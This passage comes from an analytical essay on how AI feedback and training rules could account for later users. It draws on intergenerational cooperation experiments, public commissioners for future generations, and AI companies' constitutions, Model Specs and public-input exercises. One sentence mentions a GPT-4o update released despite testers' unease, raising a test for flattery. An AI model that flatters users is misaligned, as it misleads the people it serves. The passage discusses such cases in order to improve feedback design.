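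The evidence that discussion helps is weaker when there is no spokesperson. In the experiment by Koirala and colleagues described earlier, discussion alone produced a small gain that was not statistically significant in a simple test. Groups that also wrote down reasons and advice for their successors did clearly better than groups that only voted, but not clearly better than groups that only held a discussion. The samples were small, with 19 chains of groups in all.

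People who had to give reasons for their choice still sometimes gave selfish ones. Groups that chose the sustainable option often wrote that they should not harm others, while groups that chose the selfish one typically wrote that it gave them more points. Each additional member classed as prosocial in a separate test raised a group's chance of choosing sustainably by about 11 percentage points, nearly as much as discussion and written reasons did together (14 points).

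Most labelers work alone, so a spokesperson would usually have no group to address. The method would suit a panel writing a rubric or a set of principles better than ordinary comparisons. In a panel of three, one expert could argue on behalf of people who will rely on the model but can't judge its answers. This would be harder than the students' task, because the students knew that their successors wanted more money.

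### Imagining the other side

People who work alone can be asked to imagine being their successor before they decide. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, tried this with a one-person dilemma game. Players first imagined being the next generation and said what they would want the current one to choose, then made the real decision from their own position. Each player faced 36 situations with different histories and payoffs.

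The 42 people who did this chose the sustainable option in 44.5% of situations, compared with 33.7% for the 55 people who did not. Comparing one figure per person gave a p-value of 0.072, which is suggestive at best. The difference looks highly significant if every choice is counted separately, but choices by the same person are not independent. The effect of the exercise may be larger than the raw difference, because only 33% of the people who tried it were prosocial, compared with 55% of the others. After adjusting for this and for the situations, the researchers estimated the effect at about 16 percentage points. It was strongest when continued selfish choices would soon have exhausted the resource.

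Other ways of directing attention to the future have also had some success. Bosetti, Dennig and colleagues' *Forward-looking belief elicitation enhances intergenerational beneficence* (2022) describes an online experiment with 1,378 people. Players who had inherited little contributed 46% of the time, and asking them to forecast what future generations would do raised this to more than 60%. Anthropocene's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present* (2024) reports a study in which thinking about future generations made people more willing to sacrifice for them, but the effect did not appear among men.

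Kuo and colleagues tested the idea on carbon taxes, in a survey of 950 people in Taiwan. About half imagined traveling by time machine to 2050 and wrote down what they found. They were then told that they were back in the present as representatives of future generations, and that today's emissions would affect the climate later. All participants compared four carbon taxes with a policy that had no carbon tax. Those who had imagined the journey were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer each tax.

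This could partly be a demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone just named a representative of the future can easily guess that answer. Every respondent also received the same voucher, so supporting a tax cost them nothing. Three of the taxes were not clearly a sacrifice even as described, since respondents were told they would raise national income and the incomes of the poorest. However, support rose just as much for the fourth tax, which offered no rebates and would lower national income by 1.9%.

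A demand effect is a problem for researchers who want to know what people really prefer, but a company that wants labelers to consider later users may not mind if they do so because they know the company expects it. The company should worry more about whether the effect lasts. These studies measured choices soon after the exercise, and a labeler who imagines a later user with some care on the first task may do so mechanically by the five-hundredth.

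Labelers also can't learn missing facts by imagining a user. A labeler who pictures a user wanting reassurance about a symptom may still not know that the symptom is dangerous.

### Binding the people who come later

People who care about distant successors may still hesitate to make a sacrifice for them if the next group can waste it. Kuo and colleagues describe a study of discussions in which people gave up on the sustainable option partly because later groups might not continue the effort. One response is to bind the next group in advance. *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Perez, 2022) lists AI safety, climate change and asteroid impacts as problems that successive generations have to keep working on.

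In *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, Halali and Perez (2025) let players bind future generations to go on preserving a common pool. Many players supported doing so even though it cost them money. More chains of generations preserved the pool when players had this option, and later groups tended to keep using it. Halali and Perez conclude that people will give up money for distant generations as well as for the next one.

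But people who can bind others can also use that power for their own benefit. In Dengler, Gerlagh and colleagues' *Climate Policy Commitment Devices* (2017), three players decide in turn whether to take a unit from a shared stock of two. Taking a unit earns 6 points. If both units remain at the end, the climate is stable and everyone receives 8 points. If one remains, there is a 50% chance that everyone receives the 8 points, so each player can expect 4. In one version, the first player can give up 1 point to stop the other two from taking anything, and can still take a unit.

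| Expected points | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is bound and everyone is selfish | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Player 1 binds the others and takes a unit | 9 | 4 | 4 | 17 |
| Player 1 binds the others and takes nothing | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 |
| Everyone holds back voluntarily | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

A selfish first player does best by binding the others and taking a unit. The total rises from 12 to 17 and the third player gains, but the second player loses 2 points and has no say. In the laboratory, participants chose to pay for the device, and it reduced the amount taken. But their own payoffs depended on the final state of the climate, so this was not a pure test of generosity toward successors.

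People who inherit a rule may also treat it differently from people who chose it. Langenbach and Tausch (2017), in *Inherited Institutions*, studied this with 300 participants in groups of three. Each person had 20 points to keep or contribute, and every point contributed gave each member half a point. Some groups had a rule that fined anyone who didn't contribute all 20. The fine was only 4 points, while a person who contributed nothing gained 10 before the fine, so the rule could work only if people respected it for reasons other than self-interest.

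Some groups voted on the rule, and a random draw decided it for others. A second set of groups then inherited the outcome and learned how it was decided, but not how much their predecessors had contributed.

| Average contribution, out of 20 points | Groups that received the rule first | Groups that inherited the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule adopted by vote | 14.3 | 10.9 |
| Rule imposed by chance | 10.1 | 10.5 |
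| No rule, by chance | 8.1 | 7.9 |
| Rule rejected by vote | 4.0 | 4.7 |

Voting for the rule made people more cooperative in their own group, but their heirs behaved like heirs whose rule had been imposed by chance. However, heirs who knew that their predecessors had rejected the rule contributed less than heirs who lacked it by chance, perhaps because they took the rejection as a sign that people were uncooperative. That comparison involved only 30 people on each side and was barely significant (p = 0.045).

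If labelers react similarly, a company can't expect an earlier panel's approval of a set of principles to make new recruits follow them more faithfully. Langenbach and Tausch argue that rules need fresh approval from time to time to keep the benefits of participation. A failed vote could also do lasting damage, so a company should find out whether labelers are likely to approve a duty to later users before asking them to vote on it.

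Regular approval makes a commitment easier to escape. The main difficulty with binding successors is that the commitment may be wrong. In the games, everyone knew what successors needed, and those needs didn't change. People who write rules for AI systems can be wrong about what successors will need and about whether those needs will change. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of being right, and does 10 units of good a year if it is right and 10 units of harm a year if it is wrong. If nobody can change it for ten years, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 units.

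Now suppose that successors review the rule after two years and always drop it if it is wrong. They may also drop a good rule for selfish reasons, with probability s. The expected value becomes

$$0.8\,(100-80s)-0.2\times 20 = 76-64s$$

The review is better if s is below 25%. If the rule has a 95% chance of being right, the review is better only if s is below about 5%. The case for a permanent commitment therefore depends on confidence in the rule and distrust of the people who will inherit it. Present decision-makers will have trouble judging either, since they tend to trust their own judgment and will not meet their successors.

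The difficulty is smaller when a commitment binds people other than those it protects. In the pool games, each later group benefited from its predecessors' restraint but also had to restrain itself. If an AI company promised not to train on how long users stay in a conversation, the promise would bind its future managers but not its users. But a promise that its models will always give the same answer to a disputed moral question would impose today's opinion on users, including those who later have good reasons to reject it.

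## Public bodies that speak for future people, and their record

A government can appoint someone to argue for future people whenever a decision would affect them, rather than fixing an answer in advance. Israel and Hungary created such offices, Wales still has one, and Finland gives the task to a committee of its parliament. Spokespersons in laboratory games had ten minutes to discuss two options, but these officials have had to argue about motorways, smog and public spending, often with politicians who could cut their budgets or abolish their posts.

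| Body | Main task | Strongest power | Answers to | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Examine bills for harm to future people | Delaying a bill | Parliament | Closed in 2006 |
| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Handle environmental complaints | Calling on the state to act | Parliament, at first directly | A deputy's post since 2012 |
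| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Advise public bodies | Formal reviews that public bodies must answer | Welsh ministers, for funding | Active, with reform under discussion |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Study long-term developments | Replying to the government's report on the future | Parliament, whose members sit on it | Active |

### Israel's power to delay

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up its commission in 2001. According to the World Future Council (2016), a foundation that campaigns for future generations, a special parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitutional affairs committee. Shoham could initiate bills, examine any other bill for possible harm to future generations, and attach an opinion to it.

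FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) describes delay as perhaps the commission's most significant power. If a government has three weeks left to pass a bill and the commissioner is entitled to four weeks to study it, ministers may prefer to change the bill, even though the commissioner has no vote. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations (2001-2006)* notes the World Future Council's argument that the commission had an informal veto over lawmaking.

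This power did not save the commission, which closed in 2006 after one term. Two academics cited it as a warning against making such a commissioner too powerful, in evidence to the Welsh inquiry that produced the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026). Their explanation is plausible, because legislators had an obvious reason to resent someone who could delay their bills. But one closure is not enough evidence that the power to delay was the cause, since a parliament may also close an office to save money or because its original supporters have left.

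### Hungary's ombudsman becomes a deputy

Hungarian campaigners drafted a bill for an ombudsman in 2001, but it failed. According to the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2009*, all five parties in parliament agreed on the post six years later. Parliament elected the ombudsman by a two-thirds majority for a six-year term. The first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, ran an independent office.

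His office took up cases as large as a planned military radar station above the city of Pécs, but it had little control over some everyday decisions. In an interview, The Solutions Journal asked about the local government's unwillingness to enforce its own traffic restrictions during smog alerts in Budapest. The ombudsman answered that the best his office could do was publish good information and public health data. It could not make the city enforce an existing rule that would have protected people alive at the time.

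When Hungary's new constitution took effect on January 1, 2012, the country also reorganized its ombudsmen. According to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page from the resulting office (AJBH), the change merged the separate offices and turned the three independent ombudsmen into deputies. The two-thirds rule had prevented a narrow majority from choosing the ombudsman for future generations, but it could not protect the office from a parliament with enough votes to rewrite the constitution. Because the reorganization also affected the other ombudsmen, it is weak evidence that politicians objected to this one in particular.

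### The Welsh commissioner and the motorway

The Welsh post has outlasted both, though it has fewer powers than Israel's commission had. It was created by the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, which obliges public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The commissioner promotes this principle and advises on how to apply it. Wales has more powerful commissioners for other purposes, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, who can set legal standards and check that organizations meet them.

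The future generations commissioner's strongest tool is a formal review under section 20 of the Act. Public bodies must provide evidence and respond to the commissioner's recommendations, but they do not have to carry them out. By March 2026, there had been only two such reviews, both under the first commissioner, Sophie Howe. A third, Future Generations Wales' *Section 20 Review* (2026), concerns Project Ynni. The low number may understate the tool's effect. Howe told the Senedd committee that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to prompt action.

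Reviews are also expensive, and Welsh ministers control the commissioner's budget. The office paid for earlier reviews from its reserves, but a change in accounting rules now prevents it from holding any. The committee called this unacceptable and recommended that the Senedd, the Welsh Parliament, take over appointing and funding the commissioner. It also suggested letting the commissioner start legal challenges, since nobody had yet used the Act successfully to challenge a public body's decision.

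One documented failure concerns preventive spending, which costs money now and may save much more later. The commissioner had recommended reserving some public money for it, in amounts that would rise over time. The Auditor General for Wales asked the government to look for other ways to encourage such spending as well. The government rejected the Auditor General's recommendation, arguing that reserved funds would leave local bodies less able to manage their own budgets and that preventive spending was hard to separate from the rest. These objections are reasonable, but the rejection left the benefits to future people dependent on each year's budget negotiations.

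The office's own account is more favorable. In Future Generations Wales' *A year of impact powering change*, the commissioner reports that public bodies had accepted or adopted more than half the recommendations in a major 2025 report. A count like this gives an easy change of procedure the same weight as a difficult change of policy.

The best-known Welsh case is a plan to build a motorway around Newport to relieve congestion on the M4. Howe considered the road incompatible with the Act, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Response to M4 report findings*. It would have cut into wildlife-rich wetlands and conflicted with Wales's carbon targets. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, rejected the road in June 2019 in a decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor Around Newport*.

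Howe got the outcome she wanted, but her influence on it is hard to isolate. *A U-turn too far* (Black, 2026) gives both cost and the environment as Drakeford's grounds, and cost alone might have been enough. Later that month, Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, reported that Howe had arranged a meeting with the government to discuss fundamental differences in how they interpreted the Act.

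The decision did not settle the matter. On October 6, 2026, a new Welsh Government announced an 18-month study of road improvements (Nation.Cymru, *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road options*, 2026). The government has ruled out the old route, but the options could include a new motorway. Labour, whose first minister canceled the road, now supports an amended version. Derek Walker, the current commissioner, urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*, 2026).

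The government had also narrowed the alternatives before Walker spoke. Ames (2026) points out in *In search of the least best solution* that an earlier review of congestion left out tolls and road charges because ministers were not pursuing them. A commissioner can criticize such a choice but cannot restore the excluded options. Any new government can reconsider a decision not to build a motorway, but a motorway is very hard to remove once built, so people who want to keep the wetlands have to win every time the question comes up.

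The Auditor General found that the Act was changing conversations and influencing long-term planning, but that some public bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned the Senedd committee about organizations that adopt the Act's language but continue to work against its aims.

### Finland's politicians study the future

Finland has elected politicians speak for future people, which avoids a conflict between them and an outside guardian. All 17 members of its Committee for the Future are members of parliament. Every government must publish a report on the country's long-term development, and the committee replies to it, according to Rathenau Instituut's *Our foreign partners (6)*.

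Finland's Committee for the Future has little opportunity to stop a particular decision. Arter (2000), in *The Model for Parliaments in the Future*, found that the committee was not routinely involved in lawmaking and described its role as helping to set a wider agenda. It has occasionally worked on a specific law. For example, the Finnish Parliament's *Committee for the Future* lists a 2014 report on an experiment that gathered ideas from the public for a law on off-road traffic. Such an experiment can improve how a law is made, but it gathers ideas only from people alive today.

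There is better evidence that the committee changes its own members. *A More Future-Oriented Legislature* (Hanretty and Koskimaa, 2025) measured how far politicians' speeches focused on the future before, during and after their service on the committee, and found a statistically significant effect. Comparing the same people over time helps rule out the possibility that the committee simply attracts politicians who already think ahead. But the study measured only speeches, and politicians who talk about the future may still vote for what is popular now.

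### Promises at the UN and in the European Union

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the United Nations Declaration on Future Generations, committing states to take their descendants' interests into account. They only "took note" of a proposal for a Special Envoy who would promote those interests across the UN. The job description and budget were ready by July 2025, but *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026) reports that the UN's budget committee had declined to fund the post in June. In August 2026, the appointment was still on hold because of the UN's finances and internal reforms. States will next formally review the Declaration in 2028.

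The European Union has made more progress. In March 2026, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness. The strategy strengthens a "youth check" that screens major proposals for their effects on young people. The Commission also promises an index of inequality between generations and a progress report in early 2028. It is too early to judge whether the strategy has changed any laws.

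The youth check covers people who can already speak for themselves, while the unborn depend on officials' forecasts. In their press remarks on the strategy, Mînzatu and Glenn Micallef, the commissioner responsible, mentioned a chair that stood for the unborn and those too young to speak. Micallef acknowledged that agreeing on a definition of intergenerational fairness had been the hardest part of the work, according to the European Policy Centre's *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*.

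### What entitles anyone to speak for absent people?

Even a spokesperson with good intentions faces an objection from democratic theory:

1. A representative is entitled to act for people because they chose that person and can remove them.
2. People who do not yet exist can neither choose nor remove anyone.
3. Therefore, nobody is entitled to act as their representative.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that authorization and accountability, the two parts of the first premise, do not fully explain representation, because a representative must also act in people's interests and be responsive to them. One could therefore reject the first premise, but a spokesperson for the unborn would still have nobody to respond to.

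One reply is that some interests are obvious without asking. An infant does not choose a guardian, but the guardian knows that the infant needs food and safety. Present decisions may affect who is born, a puzzle associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, but whoever is born will need clean water. This justifies speaking up against serious harm but is less helpful when basic interests compete. People in Newport in 2060 may want both wetlands and a reliable journey to work, and nobody today knows how much of one they would give up for the other.

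Another reply accepts the conclusion but denies that future people need a representative in the usual sense. In *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss argued that each generation holds the planet in trust for those that follow. Trustees have duties to people who did not appoint them. On this view, the Welsh commissioner's authority comes from living voters, whose elected parliament imposed a duty on public bodies. Koskimaa and Raunio (2024) make a related point about Finland, where involving elected legislators is expected to make long-term policymaking more legitimate. But the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can eventually take a bad trustee to court, whereas by the time future people can sue over decisions made before they were born, it is too late.

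A more modest duty is to leave future people able to make their own decisions. Dennis Thompson defended a version of this in *Representing Future Generations* (2010), arguing that present citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process. A spokesperson with this duty has to guess less about what future people will want. In the Newport case, the duty favors waiting, because future people could still build the road but could not easily restore the wetlands. However, waiting leaves today's drivers stuck in traffic.

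All three replies allow capture, in which an interest group uses the spokesperson's position for its own ends. Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that environmental campaigners elect members of parliament to act for future generations. These members would have voters, but the voters would be living people with their own opinions. If the members opposed nuclear power, future people who wanted cheap low-carbon electricity could not object. An ordinary lobbyist may be just as biased, but does not claim to have the support of absent people.

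Giving future people more weight also means giving living people less. Suppose 55 of 100 elected members support a bill and 45 oppose it. If parliament adds 15 seats for future generations and all 15 deputies vote against the bill, it loses by 60 to 55. That may be right if the bill would do lasting damage, but voters would have lost a decision that their own representatives had won, and they could not remove the deputies responsible. Allocating seats in proportion to future populations would be worse, since the unborn could outnumber the living many times over and their deputies would then decide every vote.

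An adviser without a vote, like the Welsh commissioner, largely avoids this objection because ministers still make the decisions and answer to voters for them. The objection applies more strongly to Israel's commission, which could delay the work of elected members.

### What one parliament creates, another can repeal

Future people cannot defend an office that speaks for them, so its survival depends on people alive now. If each new parliament had a 20% chance of abolishing it, the office would have about a 33% chance of surviving five parliaments. Public support could improve those odds, but few voters are likely to defend an office they have not heard of, and the Senedd committee, which consulted nearly 350 people, found that awareness of the Welsh Act was generally low.

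The risk of repeal also affects how much power to ask for. Suppose a government makes one harmful long-term decision a year. A strong body that stops 30% of them and lasts five years would stop 1.5 on average. A weak body that stops 5% and lasts 30 years would stop the same number. Asking for less power is therefore reasonable if weaker bodies last longer. Israel and Wales fit this pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to be a good test of it.

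The effects of these bodies are hard to measure because there are few of them and no government assigned them at random to some decisions and not others. Countries that create one may already care more than most about the future, so comparing them with countries that have none could exaggerate the benefit. Several witnesses told the Senedd committee that it was hard to prove that the Act had caused a particular decision. Governments have created such offices, and officeholders have publicized neglected interests, but governments have also ignored, demoted or closed the offices. This record doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much they have benefited future people.

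As with the binding commitments in the games, the possibility of repeal can also help later people, by letting them remove a guardian who misjudges what they want.

### Later users who can answer for themselves

The objection about consent is much weaker for AI feedback. Most people who will use a model in the year after its training are already alive, so a developer can ask them what they want and how well someone spoke for them. Suppose a spokesperson predicts that 70% of users will want a chatbot to correct their mistakes without being asked. Three months after release, the developer surveys a random sample of 1,000 users and finds that 45% do, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The developer can then change the instructions and rely less on that spokesperson's predictions. By contrast, nobody can check a commissioner's view of what Newport will need in 2060 until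 long after the decision.

Surveys have the same limits as hindsight feedback and miss people who never use the product, though a developer could interview some of those people. A spokesperson is most useful for people nobody can ask yet, including young children who will grow up with later models.

An AI company has a weaker claim than a parliament to be a trustee for those people. Voters elect a parliament and can replace it, while a company's users are spread across many countries and usually have no vote in how it is run. The company's managers would appoint the spokesperson, pay for the work and decide whether to follow the advice, which is more control than Welsh ministers have over their commissioner. Abolishing the Welsh post would take a change in the law and a public debate, whereas a company could end a similar role by internal decision unless a contract or a regulator required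 it to keep the role.

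## Feedback arrangements at AI companies, and designs that would count later users

AI companies already have procedures for deciding what feedback should reward, and some ask outsiders for their views. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, each describing how the company wants its models to behave.

### Written rules and public input

Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution with a much longer version in January 2026. Anthropic says Claude itself uses the document to write training examples and rank possible answers, and that the company can train future versions on the results.

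*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) warns that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. It accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve probably does. This protects the same user later, provided the model correctly guesses what they would endorse.

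Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on the text. It had consulted more broadly in 2023, when it and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on principles. Anthropic then trained an experimental model on the result. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, looked for attempts to make this kind of training more participatory and found only one, limited to US citizens.

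In 2026, Anthropic also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hopes the discussions might inform the constitution, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. One session led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminds it of its ethical commitments during a task, and Claude then misbehaved less in several internal tests. The advisers have no vote, but this case shows that their informal advice can affect a model.

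OpenAI's procedure is more open to its own staff. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The document usually describes behavior that the company expects its models to achieve within three months. That limit applies to the behavior described, and OpenAI may still consider consequences that take longer.

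OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's largest attempt to gather public input. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But the model had been trained partly on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from the preferences of earlier labelers.

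A researcher and a reasoning model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that no participant could see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

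| Process | People consulted | Timing | How the company combined their views | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public experiment, 2023 | About 1,000 US adults | Before training an experimental model | Votes on principles | None scheduled |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | After GPT-4o's release, before the next Model Spec | Rankings, compared with a model's reading of the Spec | Further rounds intended, no date |
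| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Outside experts, earlier Claude models | During drafting | The writers' judgment | No fixed date |
| Anthropic's dialogues, 2026 | More than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | After the constitution appeared | Discussion | More groups to follow |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Employees, with public comments | Continuously | Discussion among staff | When a problem, policy or product requires it |

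None of these processes was binding on the company. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority over Claude's other training and guidance, but Anthropic can rewrite it, and the text does not specify who must approve an amendment. OpenAI is less likely to adopt public proposals that concern the Model Spec's higher-ranking rules.

The participants in OpenAI's exercise judged answers as soon as they read them, so their rankings have the same weakness as a thumbs-up. Combining the rankings can also hide what people meant. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed 1,500 people's written instructions for an ideal AI. Of these people, 49% asked for truthfulness, the only value requested by more than a quarter, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views. The instructions averaged only 40 words, so they probably show what first came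 to mind.

Anthropic (2026) reports that it asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. A company that can survey that many people could survey a few thousand of them again after they have seen how the AI's answers worked out for them.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors could in principle check whether a company's feedback neglects later users. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access so the team could evaluate the safety of Anthropic's systems. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes that the law provide for evaluators inside leading AI companies.

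Someone with an employee's access could probably read labelers' instructions and rubrics. It is unclear whether any of these assessors has a mandate to review them or could make the company change them. An evaluator checking whether a model deceives its developers might reasonably ignore a rubric that leaves students slightly worse at mathematics. An agreement covering feedback would have to list the relevant material, such as the instructions, sample comparisons, the weight of each reward signal and any user surveys after release.

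### A rule that pleases students and harms them

Suppose a company is training a chatbot to help students with mathematics. In January, it tells labelers to prefer complete solutions over answers that leave the student a step to work out. After the chatbot is released in March, students finish their homework sooner, rate it highly and keep using it. In September, they take an exam without the chatbot, and 62% pass, compared with 70% of similar students who used the previous version.

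Several arrangements might help the company discover or correct this mistake.

| Design | When the company could discover the problem | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay | January | An expert foresees the harm and can object to the rule |
| Spokesperson with power to delay | February | The spokesperson suspects the rule and asks for a test |
| Panel of users | April, or September | The panel includes a skills test or exam results, and users of the old version |
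| Scheduled revision | The first review after the exam | Somebody has collected the results |
| Expiry dates and records | Never by themselves | They help correct the problem after someone discovers it |
| Median of proposals | Probably never | Most of the people making proposals would have to oppose the rule |

### Asking the same people again

A company could recruit 1,000 students in March, give half of them the new version and half the old one, and follow them until September. The eight-percentage-point gap in the pass rate would then exceed the margin of error, which would be about six points. If half the students dropped out, the margin would grow to just over eight points and the company could no longer be confident that the gap was real.

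Asking the students in April whether they are satisfied would not reveal the problem, because they are pleased. A ten-minute test without the chatbot might reveal it five months before the exam. The panel therefore has to measure something the students may not notice, and somebody has to decide beforehand what to measure.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried a small version of such a panel in their two-week browser study. They paid each participant between $40 and $100, depending on bonuses. At the maximum rate, two weeks with 1,000 people would cost $100,000, and six months would cost more. Homework and assignments made up 69% of the recorded conversations. A related email could trigger a second rating, but it did not prove that the person had acted on the advice. The software also missed conversations on phones.

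Participants also revised some ratings upward, including 18 of the 54 relevance ratings they changed. Later feedback can therefore correct a low rating for a useful answer that made a poor first impression. However, a long-running panel may become unrepresentative if being asked repeatedly makes its members warier of the chatbot.

### Paying later for results

A company could hold back part of a feedback provider's pay until it knew how the answers had turned out. This would work better for an expert who writes a whole rubric than for a labeler who makes a few comparisons, because the company can connect the result to the expert's work.

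Suppose a mathematics teacher receives $4,000 for writing the rubric and will receive a $1,000 bonus if students who use the new version pass the exam at least as often as the others. If the teacher thinks the complete-solution rule lowers the chance of earning the bonus from 80% to 30%, following the rule costs $500 in expected pay, which gives the teacher a financial reason to object to it in January. In Rangel's terms, the bonus substitutes for a backward good because it gives the teacher something to lose by neglecting later users.

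The arrangement would be unfair if the company insisted on the rule and then withheld the bonus, so an expert who objects to the rule in writing should be able to keep the bonus. Luck could also change the result, for example through a harder exam or a bad teacher at one school. People who need the money at once may refuse the work, so the company would have to pay the bonus on top of a normal fee.

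The evidence for deferred pay is indirect, since it comes from theory and simulations. A trial could randomly assign rubric writers to receive either a bonus for later results or the same amount immediately, then compare how often each group challenged a bad rule.

### Records and expiry dates for feedback

A provenance record shows where each piece of training data came from. For a comparison, it could include the date, the version of the instructions, the kind of person who made the judgment and every model trained on the comparison. When the exam results arrive in September, the company could use the record to find the comparisons labelers made under the January rule. Without the record, it might have to guess which ones those were or discard much more data.

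With an expiry date, the company must stop using a comparison after a set time unless someone renews it. If comparisons last a year, those from January remain in use for about four months after the exam. Expiry also does little good if the instruction stays the same, because new labelers will make the same choices. Replacing 100,000 human comparisons every year would cost at least $100,000, and the company would lose some good judgments along with the bad ones.

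Deleting the comparisons would not remove their effect from finished models, or from text those models have written. The record would have to track the use of that text in training each successor. Published data is even harder to withdraw. OpenAI released the data from its collective alignment exercise so that other researchers could build on it, and an expiry date set by OpenAI could not make them delete their copies.

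AI companies may keep some of the necessary records for other reasons. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, largely to detect theft, sabotage and tampering. If these records include labelers' instructions and judgments, the company could also use them to trace a bad rule. The roadmap also included a goal of systematically checking training data against the constitution by October 1, 2026. Such a check would find feedback that departs from the constitution, but not mistakes in the constitution itself.

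### A spokesperson who can delay a change

A company could appoint someone to speak for later users, notify that person in advance of changes to its instructions, and let them delay any change for 30 days. Israel's commissioner for future generations had a similar power over bills. In the example, the spokesperson could ask in February for 200 students to practice with each version and then solve problems alone. The company might then discover the harm before releasing the model.

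This depends on somebody suspecting the rule. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' vague unease, but a spokesperson could have turned that unease into a test for flattery.

A cautious spokesperson will also delay many harmless changes. Suppose a company proposes 100 changes a year and five are harmful. The spokesperson delays three of those five, but also ten of the other 95. If each needless delay costs $50,000, the ten cost $500,000, so catching a harmful change has to be worth about $167,000 on average for the post to pay for itself. A company could make that more likely by letting the spokesperson delay only changes that affect many people or are hard to reverse.

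Leading companies can tolerate some delay. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But management chose that delay, and it could ignore or replace a spokesperson who demanded one it didn't want. Giving the spokesperson a fixed term and requiring the reasons for each delay to be published would make doing so more awkward.

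### Medians and scheduled reviews

Median voting worked well in the pool game but would probably fail here. Suppose five people propose how many points out of ten the rubric should give for a complete solution. Four like the convenience and propose 8, 7, 7 and 6, while an experienced teacher proposes 2. The median is 7, so the only person who foresaw the harm has almost no effect. The method takes little effort and would help if one enthusiast had proposed 10 against everyone else's wishes.

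A scheduled review would at least make the company look at the rule again. OpenAI says it usually updates the Model Spec in response to public feedback, problems that staff notice, policy changes and new products. Students who failed an exam might never connect the failure with the chatbot, so the harm to them might not prompt an update.

The date of the review should depend on when the consequences become visible. A review in June would find satisfied students and might make the company more confident in its mistake. A review in October could use the exam results, if someone had arranged to collect them. Frequent reviews take staff time and can make the rules unstable, which OpenAI says it wants to avoid.

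A company can also postpone its own deadlines. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the target date for a security research project from May 15 to September 30, saying it wanted the staff to do other security work. The reason may have been good, and outsiders could see the change because Anthropic had published the original date. Publishing a date for reviewing feedback rules would give later users the same modest protection.

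### Taking turns over time

Researchers have also proposed judging an AI system by how it treats different people over a period. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest "temporal pluralism", in which a system serves different people's values at different times. When a decision has to disappoint someone, later decisions can compensate them.

Their example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has eaten at the kind of restaurant they prefer, and multiplies all the counts together:

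$$W=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\prod_{j=1}^{n}u_{ij}$$

Here n is the number of friends, k is the number of checks, and $u_{ij}$ is friend j's count at check i. Multiplication favors balance, because a very low count for anyone pulls down the whole score.

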